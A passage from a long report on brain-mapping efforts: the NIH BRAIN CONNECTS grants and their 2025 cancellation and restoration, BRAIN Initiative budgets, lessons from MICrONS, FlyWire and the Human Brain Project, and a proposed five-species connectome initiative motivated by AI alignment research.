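The US government is also paying for ways to map the mouse brain, but it has divided the work among many separate teams. Its program, BRAIN CONNECTS (BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales), is part of the BRAIN Initiative, through which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies have funded new tools for studying the brain since 2014.

NIH expects the program to last ten years, according to its May 2026 call for applications, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*. In the first five years, teams develop methods that are fast and cheap enough to map a whole brain, and the mapping itself would follow in the next five. In mice, the methods must show connections between individual cells, down to the synapse. In humans and other primates, whose brains are much larger, they only have to show which regions are connected.

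In the first round, in 2023, NIH awarded 11 grants to teams at more than 40 institutions. It projected that the grants would total $150 million over five years, less than the $200–300 million Wellcome estimated for imaging alone of a single mouse brain. The grants pay for methods and for large samples to test them on.

### Three ways to trace connections

Five of the 11 grants develop electron microscopy for the mouse brain. Two fund large centers, one led by Harvard and the other by the Allen Institute in Seattle. A third funds a team led by Aravinthan Samuel at Harvard, which aims to make ordinary single-beam microscopes as fast as the rare and expensive ones that use many beams. The microscope first scans a section quickly at low quality. Software traces most of the wiring from that image and finds the unclear spots, and the microscope rescans only those. According to HigherGov's *Brain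 Connects*, which reproduces federal grant records, a prototype was already more than ten times as fast as an unmodified microscope when the team applied. The other two grants fund a new many-beam microscope and software for linking wiring diagrams to data on gene activity.

Three grants use genetic barcodes. A virus gives each neuron a random stretch of RNA, which spreads along the axon. Researchers then cut up the brain, sequence the RNA in each piece and look for matching barcodes. A stretch of 20 letters has about a trillion possible versions, so almost none of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share one by chance. RNA barcodes mainly show which regions an axon reaches, unlike E11's protein barcodes.

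Sequencing suits large brains because it doesn't require tracing each axon through a stack of images. One team is mapping where axons go in the marmoset, a small monkey. A second team, also working in primates, wants to detect synaptic connections as well, according to HigherGov. The third uses a barcoded rabies virus. Rabies crosses synapses from the receiving neuron to the sending one, so it can carry a barcode between two connected cells. That team wants to produce an affordable wiring diagram of an entire mammalian brain, sorted by cell type.

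The remaining three grants fund imaging of human and other primate brains. The teams use some of the world's strongest MRI magnets and new X-ray sources to trace bundles of fibers between regions. One team is mapping the connections of the human brainstem, and its grant is the only one in the first round whose title names a region containing steering circuits. The map should help doctors place electrodes for deep brain stimulation, but a map of fiber bundles can't show how individual neurons produce a drive.

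### The Harvard-led hippocampus project

Jeff Lichtman's $30 million NIH grant is for mapping 10 cubic millimeters of the mouse hippocampal formation, which animals use for memory and navigation. That is ten times as much as anyone had mapped at this resolution, but only about 2% of a mouse brain. *Jeff Lichtman Awarded NIH BRAIN Initiative Grant to Map Entire Mouse Brain*, from Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department, therefore overstates the plan. The team also plans to measure its speed and costs to find out whether mapping a whole brain is feasible.

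The team's method involves much less cutting than the one used for the MICrONS cubic millimeter. Technicians scan a whole brain with X-rays to choose the volume, then cut it into fairly thick sections. A microscope with many electron beams images the surface of a section, a beam of ions strips that surface away, and the microscope images the layer underneath. This avoids some of the distortion that comes with very thin sections, but it destroys the tissue, so nobody can image it again.

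Google's connectomics team handles much of the software. The Google blog post *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* (Marini, 2024) lists tools the team had already built for tracing neurons, recognizing cell types, and storing and displaying very large images. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory says it is building a platform for outside researchers. Princeton, Cambridge, MIT and the Allen Institute are also involved.

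The project needs Google's software because its $30 million grant could not have paid for proofreading by older methods. Ten cubic millimeters is a fiftieth of a mouse brain, so Wellcome's estimate implies 2,000 person-years of proofreading, costing $140–420 million. At the speed reported for Google's PATHFINDER, the proofreading would take about 74 person-years and cost $5–16 million, which is still a large part of the grant.

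Google's and Harvard's estimates of the data volume are hard to reconcile. Marini expects a whole mouse brain to take up 20,000–30,000 terabytes. The Harvard team expects its 10 cubic millimeters alone to produce tens of thousands of terabytes, which is consistent with the MICrONS figure of about 2,000 terabytes per cubic millimeter. Google's estimate may be for compressed images.

### The Allen Institute's center

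The Allen Institute's team, which includes people who built the MICrONS pipeline, is extending that approach. According to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the team plans to stain, section and image an entire hemisphere of a mouse brain at a resolution of 120 nanometers. That resolution is too coarse to follow the thinnest axons or see synapses reliably. The team would then image up to 10 cubic millimeters in full detail, along a loop that connects the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus.

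| | Harvard-led center | Allen-led center |
|---|---|---|
| Region mapped to the synapse | hippocampal formation | parts of the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus |
| Volume | 10 mm³ | up to 10 mm³ |
| Wider view | X-ray scan of a whole brain | electron microscope images of a hemisphere |
| Sections survive imaging | no | yes |
| Known federal funding | $21.5 million committed by September 2025 | $5.6 million in fiscal 2024 |
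| Scheduled end | August 2028 | August 2028 |

The Allen team can return to its sections after the first pass, which could matter for the alignment argument. Neither center plans to map the hypothalamus or brainstem in full detail. The basal ganglia help animals learn which actions earn rewards, so the Allen volume is more relevant to that argument than the hippocampus is, but Byrnes would still count most of it as learning circuitry. But if the hemisphere survives staining and cutting intact, researchers could later image the sections that contain the hypothalamus again. They would need more money and microscope time, but would not have to repeat the staining and cutting, which are two of the riskiest steps.

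Preparing a hemisphere would be useful in itself, because staining and cutting remain major obstacles for a whole brain. The Allen team hopes to standardize the staining and automate more of the cutting.

As of December 2026, neither center appears to have released its 10-cubic-millimeter map, and most public records cover only plans and payments. Harvard and Princeton were still building their microscopes in spring 2025, about 20 months into the grant. A map before August 2028 is still possible. At the MICrONS team's speed, one microscope would take 25 years to image the volume, but a microscope 12 times as fast, which Wellcome's schedule requires, could do it in about two years.

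PATHFINDER is probably the most useful advance so far from anyone connected with the Harvard project. But Google Research had been working on connectomics for about ten years by 2024 and might well have built it without the NIH grant.

### The 2025 cancellation

The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the Trump administration canceled both Harvard-led grants in spring 2025. The previous year's awards were $3.3 million for Lichtman's center and $1.1 million for Samuel's microscopes. The cancellations were part of a wider action against Harvard, which the administration accused of failing to confront racial discrimination and antisemitism on campus. It terminated or froze more than $3.2 billion in federal grants and contracts there. Partners elsewhere also lost funding because their share of the project's money came through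 Harvard.

Harvard set aside $250 million of its own money for affected research. From July 2025, scientists first had to spend most of their other outside funding, after which the university would work with them to cover up to 80% of what they had lost until June 2026. Sebastian Seung, who collaborates on the hippocampus project, hoped for some of this money but warned that it would last only a limited time. The team also looked into moving the grant to another institution.

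On September 3, 2025, a federal judge in Boston, Allison Burroughs, ruled that the government had cut Harvard's research funding unlawfully, partly because it was retaliating against the university for protected speech. The government appealed.

Federal records suggest that both grants were restored, at least on paper. HigherGov lists Lichtman's center as ongoing, with $21.5 million committed, in a record last changed on September 5, 2025, two days after the ruling. That total is the sum of $14.5 million for the first year, $3.3 million for the second and the $3.7 million third-year award listed in ConductScience's *Jeff W Lichtman*, so it includes money for the year that began after the cancellation.

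Samuel's grant also has a third-year award, of $1.1 million, but its record was last changed on August 20, two weeks before the ruling. NIH may therefore have been preparing to continue the grants before the court ruled. Neither record shows when the laboratories received the money. Samuel's grant was due to end in July 2026.

There is less evidence for 2026. ConductScience counts three NIH awards with Lichtman as an investigator in fiscal 2026, worth $7.4 million in total, compared with four worth $7.8 million the year before. Lichtman's research still has substantial federal support, but these totals cover several projects and don't prove that the hippocampus center got its fourth-year award. Work most likely resumed after some delay, though it is unclear how much time the team lost.

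The 2026 spending law now requires NIH to notify Congress before it terminates grants, according to *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, a letter from the president of the Society for Neuroscience. This would give a team's supporters some warning, but it doesn't stop NIH from canceling the grant.

### A shrinking budget

BRAIN CONNECTS began in the BRAIN Initiative's best-funded year. The initiative gets regular funding through the budgets of ten NIH institutes, and for a decade it also got money under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists the amounts up to fiscal year 2025. US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

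| Fiscal year | Regular funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027 | undecided | none | undecided |

The Cures Act set its payments in advance for each year from 2017 to 2026, and Congress has not extended them. The drop is this steep mostly because of a decision in 2023, when Cures Act funding rose by $298 million and Congress used the increase to offset a $238 million cut to regular funding. The total still went up, but temporary money had replaced about half of the regular budget, and Congress did not restore the regular funding when the temporary money declined.

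In spring 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress to give the BRAIN Initiative $468 million for fiscal 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. This would exactly double the initiative's regular funding, returning it to its 2022 level.

Congress was still negotiating fiscal 2027 funding in late November, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The president asked for an 11% cut to NIH as a whole. The House committee instead approved a 0.2% increase, and the Senate bills keep funding for most civilian research close to its 2026 level.

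However, flat funding for NIH would not protect BRAIN. If the initiative's regular funding stayed at $234 million, its total funding would fall by 45%. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science groups, shows an extra $62 million for the neurological institute that manages the CONNECTS grants. Even if the institute spent all of that on BRAIN, the initiative's total would fall by 31%.

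The first-round CONNECTS grants average $30 million a year, about 4% of BRAIN's 2023 budget. They would take up 13% of a $234 million budget. NIH says it wants a sustainable future for CONNECTS and its other large projects, but keeping them at full size would leave much less for everything else.

NIH is also paying for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* warns that this could limit the number of awards, since each one uses several years' money at once. Full payment at the start might have helped the Harvard teams, though, if they had already received the money when the administration turned against the university.

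### Later grants and the coordination center

NIH has kept adding to the program. In August 2025, the Allen Institute received a grant to develop LICONN, the light-microscope method that stains every cell, and by June 2026 NIH had committed $4.3 million to it. According to HigherGov, the plan is to combine LICONN with electron microscope data, so that researchers can match wiring to molecular cell types, and to swell pieces of tissue larger than a cubic millimeter. LICONN swells tissue about sixteenfold in each direction, which turns a cubic millimeter into about 4 cubic centimeters of gel and would turn a whole mouse brain into about two liters.

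Another recent grant is for work on cutting brain tissue into sections. According to HigherGov's *Fast-ET*, the team wants to collect sections up to 2 micrometers thick on tape and reconstruct each one in three dimensions from electron microscope images. At 2 micrometers, a brain one centimeter long would need 5,000 sections instead of 250,000. There would be far fewer sections to lose, but each loss would do much more damage.

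In May 2026, NIH reopened its competition for technology grants, with about $10 million in the first year for three to six awards of up to three years. Nonprofits and companies can apply as well as universities, so an FRO such as E11 could apply. NIH excludes any project that pays foreign partners through subawards, and says it will apply the same rule when it renews or continues existing grants. This could affect the Harvard center's work with Cambridge if NIH funds it.

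The first deadline came 42 days after the announcement, which left little time for several laboratories to agree on a plan. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that another BRAIN competition, for teams of three to six investigators, allowed only 38 days. Short deadlines favor teams that already work together. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* asks agencies to allow at least 60 days where they can, and to report continuation awards that arrive more than 14 days late. CONNECTS applicants who missed the first deadline can apply in February or October 2027.

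The Allen Institute also runs the program's coordination center, which started in January 2025 and is funded through 2029. By August 2026 NIH had committed $4.7 million to it. According to HigherGov, its staff are developing common ways to process electron microscope, light microscope and sequencing data, and a shared database that combines all three. They will also test the competing methods to help NIH decide which to use for whole brains. This may be the center's most important job, because developers tend to test their own methods under favorable conditions, as E11's pilot showed.

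### How separate grants affect speed

The best argument for funding several methods is that nobody knows which will work on a whole mouse brain. The Harvard and Allen teams are taking nearly opposite approaches to cutting and imaging, so if one fails, the other may still succeed. E11, by contrast, had to choose its method at the start. Separate grants also limited the damage from the government's dispute with Harvard in 2025, which did not extend to the Allen Institute's grant.

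Separate grants can also train more people and spread the methods further. The Harvard center planned to involve undergraduates in proofreading, and Samuel's team wants laboratories without expensive microscopes to be able to do connectomics. The extra people and laboratories may not speed up the first map, since a few central facilities will probably do most of the imaging. They would help more with the years of analysis afterward, or with comparing the brains of many animals.

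The drawback is a looser schedule. The coordination center opened 16 months after the first grants began, so teams had already made many choices about data and software before anyone was in charge of making them compatible. The two 10-cubic-millimeter maps will also come from different regions of different animals, so even if both succeed, researchers will have two separate samples, about 4% of a mouse brain in total, and won't be able to trace an axon from one to the other.

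New technology may also arrive late. A team that applies in October 2027 could start in July 2028 at the earliest and finish in mid-2031. NIH expects methods from this competition to be ready for whole brains in the program's second phase. If whole-brain mapping starts on time in 2028, that phase would be three years in when the team finished, leaving only about two years to use the team's methods.

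No team is responsible for mapping a complete mouse brain by a particular date. NIH makes these awards as cooperative agreements, which let its staff guide the work and coordinate the teams, and each center has its own leader and goals. But if both centers met all their goals and nobody went on to map a whole brain, no grantee would have failed. An FRO has one product to deliver, so its chief executive would find it harder to justify not delivering it.

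A donor-funded FRO would have avoided the 2025 cancellation, though it would depend on a few donors instead. An FRO that took federal money, as the new X-Labs do, would face a similar risk of cancellation.

Money will probably limit the second phase more than the program's structure will. With current proofreading software, an electron microscope map of one mouse brain would cost about $1.3–1.9 billion. BRAIN's regular funding for all its programs, at the 2026 level, would total $1.17 billion over five years. NIH would need a large new appropriation or a much cheaper method. E11's target is $100 million to map a whole mouse brain, which is less than the first round of CONNECTS grants.

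## What other large neuroscience projects have delivered

Several large neuroscience projects have finished, and their results give some evidence of whether scale and coordination speed up the field. Three of the best known made wiring diagrams, and a fourth, the European Human Brain Project, set out to simulate a human brain.

| Project | Goal | Money | Years | Organization | Outcome against the plan |
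|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS | wiring and activity of 1 mm³ of mouse cortex, as a way to improve AI | $100 million for three teams, plus later NIH and other money | 2016–2025 | government program; three main sites made the map | data out in 2021, roughly on time; main papers in 2025; proofreading unfinished |
| FlyWire | every neuron in a female fly's brain | no overall total | images 2018, map 2024 | online community with two central teams | complete; no firm deadline |
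| Male fly map | every neuron in a male fly's brain and nerve cord | no overall total | three years for proofreading alone | permanent institute with partners | complete; no firm deadline |
| Human Brain Project | computer simulation of a human brain | €607 million of at least €1 billion planned | 2013–2023 | consortium of 155 institutions | atlas, models and a shared platform, but no whole-brain simulation |

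### MICrONS

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, wanted software that could recognize patterns as well as its human analysts. People can learn to recognize an object from a few examples, even in a noisy or distorted picture, but the software of the time mostly could not. According to IARPA's *MICrONS*, the agency planned to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and build them into machine learning. MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is therefore the closest precedent for mapping brains to improve AI, although it studied vision rather than drives.

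IARPA chose three teams, led from Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Baylor College of Medicine, each with its own five-year approach, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The Baylor-led team made the map that became famous. Sebastian Seung, who led Princeton's part of the work, told GeekWire that the team wanted to reconstruct a volume more than 1,000 times larger than anyone had before. In 1979 Francis Crick had said it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimeter of brain and the firing of all its neurons.

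Three sites worked in sequence on one mouse. At Baylor, researchers recorded about 76,000 neurons while the mouse ran on a treadmill and watched videos. The neurons carried a protein that glows when a cell is active. After 14 recording scans within a week, Baylor shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, which cut and imaged the same piece of cortex. A serious accident in cutting would also have wasted the recordings. Princeton then traced the neurons in those images. The researchers matched recorded neurons to traced ones partly by using blood vessels visible in both sets of images as landmarks.

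The consortium released its data in 2021, about five years after starting, and published its main papers in April 2025. More than 150 researchers at 22 institutions took part, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*. The project is finished only in the sense that the images and automatic segmentation are complete. Most of the proofreading was still undone in late 2024, when only about 1% of the neurons had proofread axons.

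The scientific results are good. Researchers had already seen in small samples that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Bae and colleagues report that this holds across layers of the cortex and between visual areas. Testing this required data on both wiring and activity from the same animal.

The results for AI are much weaker. IARPA reports that in mid-2019 an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art for the first time, and that by the end of the program the teams had delivered algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes. IARPA had hoped for human-like performance from very few examples. The 2019 result also came two years before the map was publicly released, so the finished map probably contributed little to it. John Ngai, who directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, says in the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of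 Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that, after ten years, the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns is "closer to 'yes'". He expects the map to inform AI models in future. This is a discouraging precedent for the hope that a map will quickly change how developers build AI.

### Two maps of the fly

FlyWire, the project behind the female fly map, started from 21 million electron microscope images of one fly's brain that Davi Bock's laboratory, then at Janelia, had taken and released in 2018. The FlyWire team could therefore skip staining, cutting and imaging. Other groups supplied software predictions of where the synapses are and which chemicals they use. Dorkenwald and colleagues also took many of their cell types from the hemibrain, Janelia's earlier map of part of a fly brain.

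The consortium that corrected the segmentation included the fly laboratories, the volunteers, and the central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, as well as people from the Philippine company SixEleven, the Swiss company ariadne.ai, and a high school in Taiwan.

Scientists could start analyzing the fly connectome before it was finished. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* uses an earlier release with 127,978 neurons, when the optic lobes, the fly's visual centers, were about 80% complete. Most of the roughly 11,000 missing neurons were light-sensing cells, which were unlikely to change the overall results much. Because of the early release, the 15 months between Dorkenwald and colleagues' July 2023 preprint and the journal version were fairly harmless.

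Janelia, which has separate teams for connectomics and microscope technology, mapped smaller parts of the fly brain before mapping a male fly's whole nervous system. It first mapped a single column of one visual center, then seven columns, and then the hemibrain, which has about 20,000 mostly intact neurons. The male map has about eight times as many. Janelia published one optic lobe from the male specimen before finishing the rest.

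The cost of either map is hard to estimate because the work was spread over so many institutions. Proofreading the male fly map took 44 person-years, which would cost about $3–9 million at the rates implied by Wellcome's mouse estimates. An ordinary large grant could cover that, but not the proofreading of a mouse brain.

Neither fly map needed a time-limited organization, so they support the case for full-time teams and central coordination, but not for FROs in particular.

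### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project (HBP) as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year research programs planned at about €1 billion each. Its founder, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) put the simulation's planned size at tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections.

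Nobody had measured most of those connections. The project predicted the missing data from existing data, then built further predictions on the first ones. Yves Frégnac, who took part in the HBP's first phase, objects in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that this produces facts about a model and not about a brain. He recalls that most participants never expected a full simulation in ten years. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

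The open conflict began in 2014, when the three-person executive committee cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and perception, from the core program, removing 18 laboratories. On July 7, 154 neuroscientists sent the European Commission a letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the HBP was "not on course" and asked for a transparent review of its science and management. If the review could not meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to broad neuroscience funding, preferably grants to individual investigators. They also threatened to boycott the partner projects, which were to account for about half of the HBP's roughly €100 million annual budget. More than 800 scientists eventually signed the letter.

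A mediation committee of 27 scientists investigated the dispute and, with two members dissenting, agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to Scientific American. In its March 2015 report, the committee criticized the concentration of power in a few leading scientists and recommended breaking the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals (Bio-IT World, *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project*, 2015). The HBP's board had dissolved the project's executive committee in February. Money was already a problem, according to Research Professional News, because EU funding was falling while the goals widened, and national agencies were reluctant to join.

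The project then brought cognitive neuroscience back, opened some of its budget to outside researchers, and put more effort into shared tools. In 2016 it launched six platforms for work such as simulation and robotics. During its last three years it linked these platforms into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and computing services. Other results include an atlas of about 200 areas of the human brain and computer models of individual epilepsy patients. In a trial with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals, surgeons were testing whether these models help locate the source of seizures.

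The final assessments of the Human Brain Project (HBP) disagree. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) conclude that the HBP transformed its field. They count more than 3,000 publications and about 8,500 returning users of EBRAINS, and report that the project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets. But all five panel members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the interviewees they name all worked within the HBP. They attribute the full €607 million to the EU, while Scientific American attributes only €406 million of it to the EU.

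Frégnac thinks the results are disappointing for the money. He writes that the technology improved but the main ideas about how brains work hardly changed. He also complains that the HBP revised many of its objectives and that the Commission often replaced its reviewers, so no common standard applied throughout.

Part of the disagreement is about which goal should count. The original proposal promised shared computing infrastructure for brain research and, ultimately, a system that emulated what the brain can do. Pipa and colleagues judge the project mostly as infrastructure. It did deliver infrastructure that people use, but not the simulation that made it famous. The future of that infrastructure, EBRAINS, was also uncertain at first. In March 2023, the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep it running, but in January 2024 it granted that amount for work until 2026.

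Frégnac reports that the HBP created 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start and planned to spend as much on administration as on theoretical neuroscience. Yet he found that its research contracts were on average shorter than those under ordinary grants. French employers, for example, limited postdocs to two years for fear of having to make them permanent. The ten-year project therefore kept losing the people who knew how its work was done. An FRO that employs its own scientists and engineers for the whole term should be much better at keeping them.

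### Why the maps succeeded

The clearest difference is that the mapping teams could measure their product. They could count neurons and synapses, check a sample for errors, and see how much work remained. The HBP had no comparable test of whether a simulated brain was right. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not part of the project, said, "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain."

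The maps also relied on technology that already worked on a smaller scale. MICrONS researchers still had to invent many of their tools, and they faced a lot of skepticism. Alexander Bae, who worked on the project for years at Princeton, said, "We could have failed." But the researchers knew what the next step was and could tell whether it had worked. The HBP, by contrast, lacked most of the measurements it needed for its simulation and a theory of which details it could safely leave out.

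Working on a shared product seems to matter more than having a single accountable pipeline. In MICrONS, each site passed a defined product to the next. FlyWire depended on many independent groups, but all the proofreaders were correcting the same segmentation. The HBP had strong central leadership in its early years, which was one of the main complaints about it, but its platforms were separate at first. In 2023, the board member Viktor Jirsa said that the robotics work still had "zero link" to the more clinical group.

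Open data helps explain how one project speeds up the next. FlyWire could hardly have started as it did without Janelia's images, and many of its methods came from people who were also working on MICrONS. But open data doesn't distinguish the successful projects from the HBP, which also shared a great deal.

The other 2013 flagship, on the material graphene, had the same funder and length as the HBP and a similar planned budget. Frégnac reports that it delivered 60–70% of the applications it had promised, and he credits its focus on technology and its industrial style of management. So the flagship format alone was not enough to make the HBP fail. But graphene is far simpler than a brain, and the figures come from the graphene project's own final report.

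Four neuroscience projects are too few to prove any of this. Features that fit four outcomes are easy to find once the outcomes are known, and the HBP differed from the others in many ways. It studied humans, cost about six times as much as MICrONS, and had to satisfy many governments and universities.

Selection bias also makes large mapping projects look more reliable than they are. A finished map gets a special issue of *Nature*, while a team whose tissue cracks may publish very little. MICrONS funded three teams, and only one produced the celebrated map. The Allen Institute received $18.7 million for its part of that work. The program also funded a $12 million project at Carnegie Mellon and a $21 million contract for a consortium led by Harvard's Wyss Institute, which planned to use RNA barcodes. These two projects may have produced other useful science. A funder who pays for a single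 team, as with an FRO, should expect worse odds than the history of finished maps suggests.

Nobody knows when ordinary laboratories would have mapped a cubic millimeter of cortex without IARPA's program. A single grant-funded laboratory probably could not have run five microscopes for six months and also built the software, so the program very likely saved some time, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

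Projects whose outcomes are still unknown offer a fairer test of these lessons. The two BRAIN CONNECTS centers and E11 Bio all have a measurable product. Each center is using methods related to those of MICrONS to attempt a volume about ten times as large, whereas E11's roadmap requires a 50,000-fold increase over its pilot. If proven technology matters as much as it seems to, the centers should come closer to their goals than E11 does to its original schedule. MICrONS achieved an increase of about 1,000-fold, so large jumps are possible, but that one took nine years and left most of the proofreading undone.

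### Shared microscopes instead of one huge map

The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose images made FlyWire possible, would rather build a pipeline for smaller, comparative projects than map another "Mount Everest" connectome. Researchers who don't have the necessary microscopes would request the projects. Bock does not plan to attempt a mouse brain next.

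In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave Bock and his partners $19 million over five years to design and build a national neuroscience observatory. About $16 million goes to Bock at the University of Vermont and $3 million to the University of California San Diego (Flavin 2026, *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*). Vermont will provide fast electron microscopy, and San Diego will contribute sample preparation, other kinds of microscopy and data processing. *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* (University of Vermont) lists some of the questions the observatory might help answer, such as how learning changes the brain's wiring, how a shark's eye works, and how a parasite gets past the barrier that protects the brain.

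The argument for this approach is that biologists usually learn by comparing. One mouse connectome would show how one mouse was wired, but not which features came from its species, its sex or what it had learned. Many small samples could answer such questions, and a failed sample would cost little. One whole mouse map would cost $1.3–1.9 billion by current methods, enough to fund roughly 70 to 100 observatories of this size. The HBP's critics made a related argument when they asked for grants to individual investigators. Frégnac also says the HBP should have learned from the success of Germany's Bernstein network, which spent more than €200 million on regional centers for computational neuroscience.

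The drawback of small samples is that they cut through long axons. Dorkenwald and colleagues call the fly hemibrain, which covers only part of the brain, indispensable, but they needed the whole brain to trace pathways from the eyes through the central brain to the neurons that control movement. In a mammal, a sample of the hypothalamus could show how its neurons connect locally, and samples from several species could show what differs between animals that bond and animals that don't. But the samples wouldn't show where most of the signals from the rest of the brain come from.

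Small samples are a cheap way to study a steering circuit that fits mostly inside one region, but a whole map is better when nobody knows where the circuit's connections lead. A whole map of one animal would also help researchers choose and interpret samples from others. The observatory has only just started, so it is too early to know how many outside researchers will get access or how long they will wait.

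### New projects on the human brain

Two other new efforts focus on the human brain. One is Mindspan Institute, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that aims to build tools for studying the brain's molecules and wiring and then use them at scale. Its directors are Ed Boyden of MIT, whose laboratory invented expansion microscopy, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania. They promise to share tools and discoveries as freely as possible. The institute is still hiring its founding team and has not announced a budget, a timetable or any results. Given Boyden's record, it is reasonable to expect new tools, but the institute has not yet set a goal specific enough to judge it by.

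The Stanford Digital Brain Project is an attempt to predict human brain activity without mapping individual connections. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner, which locates it to within about a millimeter, and separately with magnetic sensors, which can time it to the millisecond. They then train a neural network to match both kinds of recording and the person's behavior.

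The Stanford team hopes that the combination will reveal more detail than either recording contains, perhaps as much as electrodes inside the brain would. This is still a hypothesis, and the project does not appear to have released a model yet. Like the HBP, it aims to model the whole human brain, but it has a much better test of success. The team plans to check the model's predictions against data it was not trained on and compare them with those of simpler models. It also plans to make the data and models freely available.

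## How a wiring diagram is supposed to help align AI

Neither of the large NIH centers plans to map the hypothalamus or brainstem in full detail, and mapping a whole mouse brain would cost more than an FRO like E11 usually gets. In August 2025, Marblestone and Payne proposed a separate organization to map the whole brain, including these regions, in five animals. IFP published the proposal in a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI.

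### Five brains for $150 million

The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative (CBCI) would be a five-year FRO with a budget three times the upper end of Convergent's usual range. Congress would pay for it by adding $30 million a year to NSF's budget. About $50 million would go to microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million to staff, materials and computing. The team would use barcodes, expanded tissue and light microscopes, as E11 does, check the results with an electron microscope, and let anyone use the maps.

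Two of the brains would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would come from animals with unusual social lives. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate. Tree shrews are highly territorial and more closely related to primates than mice are. Naked mole-rats live in colonies where one female breeds and most of the others work. Marblestone and Payne expect the comparison to show which circuits mammals share and which vary with social behavior, and to keep researchers from generalizing too much from a single animal.

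| Year | Promised result |
|---|---|
| 1 | working microscopes and a public sample of about 10 mm³ |
| 2 | a complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labeled |
| 3 | labeled reward circuits and an online viewer that AI laboratories can search |
| 4 | three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers look for steering circuits |
| 5 | final datasets, and microscopes open to outside users at cost |

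The schedule is extremely ambitious. The first year's sample would be 1,000 times larger than E11's published pilot and as large as the sample either NIH center hopes to map in five years. The team would then have a year to map 50 times as much. The milestones don't include a date for the female mouse.

The budget works out to $30 million per brain, compared with E11's target of $100 million for a mouse brain. IFP expects later brains to be cheaper because the team can reuse its equipment. But a tree shrew's brain weighs more than six times as much as a mouse's, so it would probably take more imaging than the other four brains combined. According to the proposal, the technology is ready for a new FRO to apply. The proposal came out about seven weeks before the PRISM preprint, whose small pilot left about half the neurons without barcodes.

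With one brain from each species other than the mouse, researchers could not easily tell whether a difference between brains came from the species or the individual animal. The species also differ in many ways that have little to do with cooperation. Naked mole-rats, for example, are nearly blind and live underground. A better comparison for the prairie vole would be the montane vole, a close relative that doesn't form lasting bonds.

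Biologists have compared these voles for decades. The best-known difference is that prairie voles have more receptors for the hormone oxytocin in one of the brain's reward regions, which a map without molecular labels would miss. However, *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen et al., 2023) found that voles bred without the receptor still formed bonds. So the receptor doesn't fully explain bonding, and wiring may be part of the explanation.

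### No sign of funding

Nobody appears to have funded CBCI as of December 2026. The most likely source was NSF's X-Labs program, since IFP had suggested that CBCI would suit one of the award types in Watney's original X-Labs plan. CBCI's $30 million a year would fit within the $10–50 million that NSF offers teams after the planning phase.

The subject, brain mapping, fits less well. NSF describes scientific instruments as the first of five topics for 2026–2027 and includes neuroscience among the first seven teams' fields, but Convergent's successful entry was its protein-mapping project, Theia Labs. None of the three topics that NSF added in September 2026, which include physical AI and computing near its physical limits, calls for brain maps. NSF also prefers technology that investors will back.

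### Why Byrnes wants the drives mapped first

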